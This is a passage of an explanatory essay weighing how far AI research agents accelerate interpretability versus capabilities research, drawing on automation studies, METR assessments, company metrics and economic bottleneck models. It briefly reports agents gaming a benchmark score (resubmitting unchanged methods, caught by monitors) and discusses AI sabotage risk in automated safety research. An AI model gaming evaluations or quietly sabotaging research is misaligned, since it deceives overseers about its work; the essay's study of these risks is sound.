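Three human experts scored attempts to reproduce claims from 16 recent papers, in which each system received only the claim. They gave Mechanist between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability, about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, a general coding agent. Part of the advantage came from specialist knowledge. When one experiment required a particular steering method, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted another. Only GPT-5.6 Sol scored the hypotheses, rating their novelty, impact and testability. None of these scores covers the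 discoveries. Although the system can run without people, Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and evaluation criteria to safeguard the reliability of its findings.

### Safety research with a score

Agents have done better in safety research when a benchmark could show which idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. People chose the failures, benchmarks and rules, and left the methods to the agents. The aim was to change the model rather than explain it, so this is not interpretability research, though some of the methods against jailbreaks used an interpretability result by editing the direction that controls refusal.

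Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, while one that closes 30% on all three scores 0.3. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved performance on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

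For a human baseline, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. In Anthropic's example, which concerns deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact, which is about what one would expect from research plans that nobody could debug. The comparison therefore shows how valuable iteration is and how cheaply agents can supply it (about $4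 an hour, against the $150 that the researchers paid each person), but it is a weak test of whose ideas were better.

A second experiment addresses that question more directly. The researchers started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. But both sets drew on the same survey of human research. In a single sycophancy run without the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. The agents also stayed close to what they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods.

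The agents occasionally gamed the score. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

How far this success extends to interpretability depends on how much of the field people can score in the same way. The study's title on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is bolder than the paper's, and according to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why automating that kind of work is dangerous. Even if no agent attempts sabotage, the agents' research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. For example, an interpretability agent might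 find a plausible but wrong set of parts.

### Whether an agent has introduced a new concept

No published case seems to show human interpretability researchers adopting a concept that an agent introduced. The closest example is an agent's revival of an old method. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude to improve sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and left it running overnight. By morning, Claude had raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed features and false alarms, from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional human input, the score reached 0.97 within another day, as high as probes trained with the right answers. Claude had found a 2010 paper on dictionary learning and turned its algorithm, which the researcher had never heard of, into a new encoder.

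Much of the gain may be specific to one artificial dataset, and other sparse autoencoder researchers had been using similar old algorithms in 2024. The work also counts as iteration under the definition used here, since the units and the measure of success stayed the same. Still, agents can evidently borrow ideas, and interpretability has gained a lot from borrowed ideas.

People can also push agents toward less obvious methods. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents restricted to methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. On sycophancy, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the novel method did worse than the usual one on sycophancy and much better on power seeking. A language model's novelty rating is a poor substitute for seeing whether researchers adopt an idea, but the result suggests that agents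 can do more than repeat the most popular approach.

The lack of an adopted concept is also weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. Mechanist's claims date from 2026, and researchers were slow to adopt sparse coding too. More importantly, most of these studies could not have produced a new concept, however capable the agent was. An agent that has to submit one item from a dictionary can't argue that dictionaries are the wrong way to divide up a network, and one that receives a list of attention heads has to explain attention heads. Mechanist had more freedom, but it also described its discoveries in terms of heads and features that people had already defined.

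## What AI agents have achieved in capabilities research

AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 expected AI to take over implementing experiments before it could create hypotheses worth testing. They were roughly right. By late 2026, agents were doing a large share of the coding and experimenting in capabilities research, while people still chose most of the problems. This seems to support the third premise, that AI assistants handle repeated testing better than conceptual work, though companies may not have let agents try choosing problems.

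Most of the evidence comes from companies that build and sell the agents. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public data on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by these companies.

### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

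The possible speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic advises readers to compare the results with one another and ignore their absolute size. The 52-fold speed-up has not made Anthropic's own model training 52 times faster. The comparison with people covers only what an expert can do in a working day, not in a month.

Still, this is a very large improvement in under a year, on work that capabilities researchers do. FlashAttention, for example, was the same kind of improvement. The task is also almost pure iteration, because Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure in advance, and Claude learns whether a change helped as soon as the code finishes running.

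### Task horizons

METR's time horizons cover a much wider range of work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR hired programmers and timed them to get these measurements. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of writing custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. The model may need much less time.

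Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. This is a 180-fold increase in two years, or a doubling about every three months. Anthropic itself estimates that task length has recently doubled every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

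The estimated trend changed partly because METR revised its test in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the old seven-month doubling.

The test has too few long tasks to tell models apart reliably above its 16-hour limit, so a model that can handle a week's work might score about the same as one that can handle three days' work. A 50% success rate is also lower than most people would accept from a colleague. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, although each model's horizon is shorter.

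Even a perfect measure of time horizons would mostly measure how well models execute tasks. In the eight-hour task, someone had already decided that the trading program was worth speeding up and specified what the faster version must still do. A model with a horizon of several weeks could carry out a substantial research project but might still be poor at choosing which project to pursue.

### Where people step in at OpenAI

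In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the total time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent's hours count equally whether or not its experiment finds anything.

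OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might only point the agent to a missing file, or it might stop the agent from testing the wrong hypothesis, so the figure includes both practical help and research judgment. "Intern" seems a fair description of a system that can do several days' work but often needs human help with tasks that would take a person a day or less.

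To see what researchers delegate, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. Some teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

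High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, which OpenAI measured in tokens. This measure may understate the agents' role in planning, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement about the division of labour is more informative: people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale systems up.

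### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic reported later that month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure, which Epoch AI developed:

- At level 0, people work without AI.
- At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
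- At level 5, AI finds the problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without any human involvement.

More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, but none that Anthropic measured was at level 5.

Under Anthropic's definition, Claude can probably lead a task that a person chose, though the word "leads" suggests that Claude decides what to work on. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why her new learning-rate schedule helps small models but not large ones, and reads its report two days later, Claude has probably led the task. The figure therefore shows a big change in how closely people supervise execution, but it is much weaker evidence about who sets the direction.

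Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate Claude's part in a project or miss a decision that people made in conversation and never recorded. These errors make the exact share uncertain, but neither easily explains a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months if the method stayed the same.

Most of this work was probably on capabilities. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work received about 6% of the computation Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computation used for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally.

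### Choosing the next step

Anthropic thinks one of the advantages people still have is research taste, by which it means judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. It tested a small part of this skill using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing.

Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour during a session. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

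The researchers had gone wrong at every one of these moments, so the models faced people at their worst. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. One can combine the two results to get a rough idea of how a model would do overall. If a fraction q of all moments are like those in the first set, and the rest are like those in the second, the model proposes the better step with probability

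0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only if q is above 0.68. A researcher would therefore do better by always following Claude's advice only if she were on the wrong track more than 68% of the time.

She could do better still by following it only when she was about to go wrong, but she would have to recognise those moments. The judge could identify them because it had access to the end of the session. Here again, having an idea is different from recognising a good one, even within one afternoon's work.

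Agents have done better when they could test their own ideas against a score. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a safety question, but the agents had to find a better way to train a model, which is also the aim of much capabilities research. The weak supervisor's own performance was the lowest expected result, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers was the highest. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two it closed.

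Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. Capabilities researchers often have the same problem with improvements they find on small models.

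Kirgis and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, so the agents could not have recalled the answers, as Haklay's interpretability agent may have done. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had spent months answering the questions in their own way.

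The agents had less trouble with execution than with producing research an expert would accept. This is consistent with *TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 outdid the best human attempts at designing experiments for a fixed problem that could be scored quickly. None of these tests let an agent decide which problem in capabilities research most deserved a year of work, so they don't show how well an agent would make that choice.

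### Whether taste will remain a human advantage

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models also used to do badly. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test is some support for this, although each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points because the test used 129 moments. Anthropic also considers the possibility that more data and computation cannot produce good judgement, in which case further progress might require a new idea comparable to the transformer.

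It also argues that agents can speed up research a great deal even with poor taste. AI rarely advances through sudden insights, Anthropic writes, and ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is a reasonable description of how researchers spend their time, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the gains, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured efficiency gain up to 2023 to two changes, one of them the transformer. If agents only speed up the work between such changes, they may help a company improve its current approach without bringing the next one much closer. But inexpensive experiments may also help someone find the next approach by chance, as Sutskever thinks would have happened with deep learning.

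### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics can be used to test whether AI systems can produce new ideas when recognising success doesn't require taste. The correctness of a proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a computer can often check it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof has been verified, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

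Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a largely automated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. He expects more research of this kind, in which machines produce results that people then have to understand.

If enough of these proofs turn out to be correct, it will be hard to maintain that AI systems are incapable of original thought. But a proof of an old conjecture does not count as a conceptual breakthrough under the definition used here, because mathematicians had already posed the question and agreed on what would settle it. The proof might contain a new idea that changes what mathematicians do next, but they can find that out only by reading it and trying the idea on other problems, which Lean cannot do for them. The manuscripts are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the third premise, that AI assistants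 can only repeat known methods, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI system would pose a good question.

### Whether capabilities research has sped up

This activity matters less if it doesn't make models better. Anthropic has said it would take specific further precautions once AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026, it reported that it did not believe its models had reached this point. The company then invited METR to check, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

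For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team mainly measured progress using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models had gained about as much in a year as they previously would have in two.

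This was more than many people had expected. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold. The data are inconclusive because the interval extends well above and below 2x.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models and benchmarks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR adds models from other companies. An earlier estimate by Anthropic, 1.7x, was lower because it left out the company's unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that the index measures tasks that are easy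 to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look faster.

Staff reported a far larger effect on their own work, estimating in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

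But even if the answers were accurate, the company might be moving only twice as fast. Suppose coding and running experiments take half of a project's time, and choosing problems and checking results take the other half. If agents did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take half as long as before, however productive people felt while coding. Anthropic has already run into this problem, as human code review became a bottleneck once Claude began writing so much of the code.

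METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI has mainly served as an assistant and has so far made few contributions fully autonomously. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR is right on both points, agents have greatly sped up capabilities research, but people still made the most important choices.

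People may also have started the acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index, records that Anthropic attributed an earlier rise in its scores to advances by human researchers, not AI. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that a research breakthrough, new data or a wave of hiring may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. Outsiders cannot check how METR separated these causes from AI's contribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

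## Which field gains more from AI research assistants

METR could estimate how much AI had sped up capabilities research at Anthropic because capabilities researchers record scores for their work. Nobody has a comparable estimate for interpretability. Without one, people have to compare the fields by the work each involves, and their answer depends heavily on how they weigh a few factors.

### Seven factors and their weights

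A forum post from January 2026 ranks ten research areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, by how soon AI would make them progress ten times as fast as they do today. Its author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means that AI could speed up the area more easily, and then took a weighted average. These are the ratings for three of the areas. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training covers the later stages that turn it into a useful assistant.

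| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Pre-training | Post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 3.12 | 5.00 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.12 | 6.75 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 7.75 | 7.00 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.88 | 7.50 | 7.38 |
| Little need for computation | 2.5 | 7.88 | 2.12 | 4.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
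| Company incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 9.38 | 9.38 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.53** | **5.37** | **6.21** |

The five capabilities areas average 6.45 and the five safety areas average 5.21. Pre-training is the only capabilities area that scores lower than interpretability, and the difference is slight.

All seventy ratings are guesses. The author rated each area after skimming some papers and reading AI-written reports about daily work in it. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then rated the same areas, and the author combined the two sets, giving five eighths of the weight to the author's ratings. The author had slightly more evidence for two factors: Google Scholar paper counts for the available data, and a small Claude model's ratings of ten papers per area for insight. The author also chose the weights, is quite uncertain about them, and spent about a week on the exercise.

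The ratings are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. Multiplying the difference between two areas by the weight of the factor shows how far that factor separates them. Pre-training's advantages over interpretability on feedback and on insight are

feedback: (7.50 − 3.88) × 2.5 = 9.05

insight: (6.12 − 4.56) × 1.5 = 2.34

The two fields differ nearly four times as much on feedback quality as on the need for insight. Interpretability makes up the difference mainly on computation, where its advantage is (7.88 − 2.12) × 2.5 = 14.4.

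Dropping the computation factor lowers interpretability to 4.57 and raises pre-training to 6.70. Dropping feedback quality instead puts interpretability first at 6.21, ahead of post-training (5.73) and pre-training (4.50). Dropping insight leaves the order of the three unchanged. On these guesses, the claim that interpretability needs more insight hardly affects the result, which depends more on feedback and computation.

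### How much feedback and insight matter

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by hiding the validation data and the scoring function on four of their *TasteVal* tasks. They told the agent only that a hidden score existed. With feedback, Claude Opus 5.0 had needed slightly less computation than the best human expert to reach the same result, a multiplier of 1.12. Without it, the multiplier fell to 0.54. The multiplier for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Hiding the score roughly halved the agents' efficiency, but neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks.

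The agents responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. A better agent can evidently make up for some missing feedback. But these tasks still had a definite score to estimate, whereas researchers have no agreed score for finding features because they disagree about what counts as one.

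Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model sort 540 of the agents' submissions by originality. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined known parts, and some changed the structure of a part, but none contained a newly invented part. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. The lack of inventions is therefore weak evidence that agents lack insight, because researchers could do well without inventing anything when they had a clear score and a 40-hour computing budget.

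A second forum post, from May 2026, ranks safety fields by how soon AI could run their whole research pipeline. Its author, who was moving into AI safety research, gives mechanistic interpretability five out of five for feedback quality but ranks it second, behind scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Scalable oversight has worse feedback, but the author thinks progress on it would make the other fields easier to automate.

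Converting the five out of five rating to a 10 and using it in the January model raises interpretability from 5.53 to 7.31, above every capabilities area except the design of software that turns models into agents. The two authors probably had different work in mind. The May post's examples are steering and probes, which researchers can check against a model's behaviour, and its author expects new methods to need human insight. A single rating for the whole field hides the difference between improving a probe, where feedback is excellent, and deciding whether a direction is a proper part of the network, where there is hardly any. A commenter on the May post suggested that the hardest parts of alignment to automate are also the most important, in which case the higher rating would mostly apply to the less important work.

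### What a bottleneck does to the comparison

A weighted average lets an area make up for a weakness with a strength, but in real research one slow step can hold up everything else. Suppose that AI makes some work 20 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest at all. If the rest originally took a share s of the time, the whole speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/20)

The shares in these examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

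| Example | Share AI can't speed up | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A field that is 40% conceptual | 0.40 | 2.3x |
| A field that is 15% conceptual | 0.15 | 5.2x |
| The same field, if it also spends half its time waiting for computation | 0.65 | 1.5x |

The less conceptual field gains more than twice as much as the more conceptual one if computation is plentiful, but its lead shrinks if computation is scarce. Spending a quarter of its time waiting for computation would cancel the lead, because agents then couldn't speed up 40% of the work in either field. Better agents wouldn't help the more conceptual field much, since even infinitely fast ones would speed it up only 2.5x.

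The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this. In his model, a large amount of one kind of work can partly compensate for a shortage of another, to a degree σ between 0 and 1. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output by a factor of at most

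h^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0, the limits are 2.5 for the 40% field and 6.7 for the 15% field, as in the simple calculation. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 for AI research, which would give limits of about 10 and 130 if that value held for both fields. A heavily conceptual field could then gain a lot from AI assistants, yet fall even further behind a less conceptual one. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation that experiments require, so it doesn't cover the third example.

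Capabilities research also has parts that are hard to check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run more efficiently, and less in designing architectures. They warn that this could produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls on the parts AI has not improved. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%, the total falls only to 55% of its original level. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured efficiency gain up to 2023 to one architecture, the transformer, so AI's ability to help with architecture design matters here.

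### Whether computation holds capabilities research back

AI companies use a lot of computation for research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training of released models took only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, and other research. These figures don't show whether more or better researchers could have done the same work with less computation.

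Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used companies' reactions to prices to estimate how easily computation and researchers can replace each other. If they can do so easily, a company should buy much more computation per researcher when computation becomes relatively cheap. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, extra research labour can largely make up for a lack of computation, but if it is 0, extra labour achieves nothing without more computation.

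Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computation fairly easily. For their second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so experiments get more expensive as the models grow. That estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

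The data don't show which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in the same year is nearly the reverse, though the two sources may distinguish research from training differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't change the result if the true ratio was constant. But a constant ratio would mean that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

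The potential speed-up depends heavily on how well research labour can substitute for computation. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. At that value, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could make progress at most about 30 times faster if computation stayed fixed. If computation and labour have equal weight in the formula, lowering the elasticity to 0.5 reduces the limit to 2. A limit of 30 would allow capabilities research to speed up far more than the tenfold in the January post, while a limit of 2 would hold it below the 2.3x of the 40% conceptual field.

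In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think the key question is whether experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve their methods. AI assistants might therefore reduce the need for computation as well as add to it.

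*TasteVal* shows some of this on a small scale, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less processor time than the best human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, which improved its measured efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and raised the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the longer thinking may not have helped. Better thinking can probably replace some experiments when each fits on one processor, but nobody has run a similar test with frontier-scale experiments.

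Companies are also buying more computation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded from the steady trends of 2019 to 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete should grow in proportion to computation. They assume that better algorithms come from investment in computation, so software alone cannot produce a runaway acceleration in their model.

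METR is confident that training computation does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, which counts against a strict version of this view. Assistants seem to have helped even though researchers still had to share the company's processors, so the 1.5x example probably understates the gain for capabilities research as a whole.

### Whether interpretability is cheap

In the January model, interpretability's lead over pre-training also depends on its high rating for needing little computation. Lowering that rating from 7.88 to 7.3 would erase the lead.

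Some interpretability research on frontier models takes very little computation. Steering experiments like those of Lindsey's team use a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model, and researchers can train a probe with little computation once they have the activations.

Attempts to find new units of analysis, such as training huge dictionaries, training networks with few connections and taking weights apart, often take much more compute. So the high rating fits work that already has good feedback better than it fits the search for new concepts.

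Access to models can also be a bottleneck. Outside researchers usually can't obtain the weights of the most capable commercial models, so they and their agents work on smaller open ones. An agent that runs experiments 20 times faster doesn't shorten the wait for access, and findings from small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

### What companies have reason to automate

Chan and colleagues give three reasons why companies may automate AI research before most other work. The field has many clear measures of success, automation would give a company a competitive edge, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own researchers work. All three apply most clearly to capabilities research. Company incentives have a weight of only 0.5 in the January model, which probably understates their effect, because a company that wants to automate an area can improve that area's ratings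 on other factors. It can pay people to write scored tasks, train agents on them and reserve processors for the experiments.

The May post rates the incentive to automate interpretability at four out of five, partly because understanding models better would also improve capabilities research. This is a good reason to expect investment in automating interpretability, but the resulting work could also speed up capabilities research, which interpretability is supposed to keep pace with. Safety teams, at least at Anthropic, also start with a small share of the compute.

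A company could deliberately favour safety work. The January post suggests that it could let safety researchers use a new model for a month before applying it to capabilities, and commit a fixed percentage of its computation to automated safety research. The first proposal would reduce a company's lead over competitors, so it may need government pressure or an agreement among companies.

### More time for concepts

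One reply is that AI assistants can help a conceptual field without doing conceptual work, by taking over the coding and experiments so that people can spend their time thinking. The January post likewise advises researchers to concentrate on insight and leave the engineering to AI.

The bottleneck calculation already includes this benefit. An interpretability researcher who used to spend 40% of her time on concepts would spend about 93% of it on them once AI did the other work 20 times faster, which is where the 2.3x comes from. A capabilities researcher's share would grow more than fivefold, from 15% to about 78%. The reply is right that assistants help interpretability, but wrong that they help it more than capabilities research.

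More time to think may not produce proportionally more ideas, because interpretability researchers have often gotten their ideas from experiments. A researcher who only reads an agent's summary may miss an unexpected result that would have suggested a new concept. Researchers may also spend much of the time they save checking the agent's work.

A stronger reply is that assistants could change how people do conceptual work. If a test takes an hour instead of a month, two researchers who disagree about a direction may settle the question by experiment. If this turned half of the conceptual work in the 40% field into work that AI could speed up, the field would be 4.2 times as fast, a far bigger improvement than faster agents alone could bring. This would work only for disagreements that the researchers could turn into predictions. Williams and colleagues' examples of belief and introspection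 suggest that this is sometimes possible.

### More results than anyone can judge

Interpretability researchers could also produce results faster without finding correct explanations any faster. Suppose that agents propose 1,000 explanations of a model's behaviour, of which 50 are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones pass the usual checks. Then 40 correct explanations and 190 wrong ones pass, so only about 17% of those accepted are correct. If just 1% of the wrong ones passed, the figure would be about 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show why feedback quality matters more when explanations are easy to generate. Ten times as many proposals would give researchers ten times as many wrong explanations to weed out, and later agents might build on the ones they missed.

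Capabilities researchers face this problem too. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The humans with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. However, a colleague can check whether the loss really fell by repeating the training run, while repeating an interpretability experiment is just as easy but may not show whether the explanation is right.

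In both fields, adding more agents also makes the work harder to coordinate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report on how dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results could limit even millions of automated researchers. When capabilities researchers have a common score, they can use it to compare and combine improvements from separate groups of agents. In interpretability, if one group explains a network in terms of dictionary items and another in terms of pieces of its weights, someone first has to work out whether the two explanations agree.

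AI companies could collect much better evidence on which field gains more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes asking staff how much AI speeds up each kind of task and comparing the answers across teams, such as those working on safety and on pre-training. Companies would need to check these estimates against results, since METR gave little weight to similar ones from Anthropic's staff.

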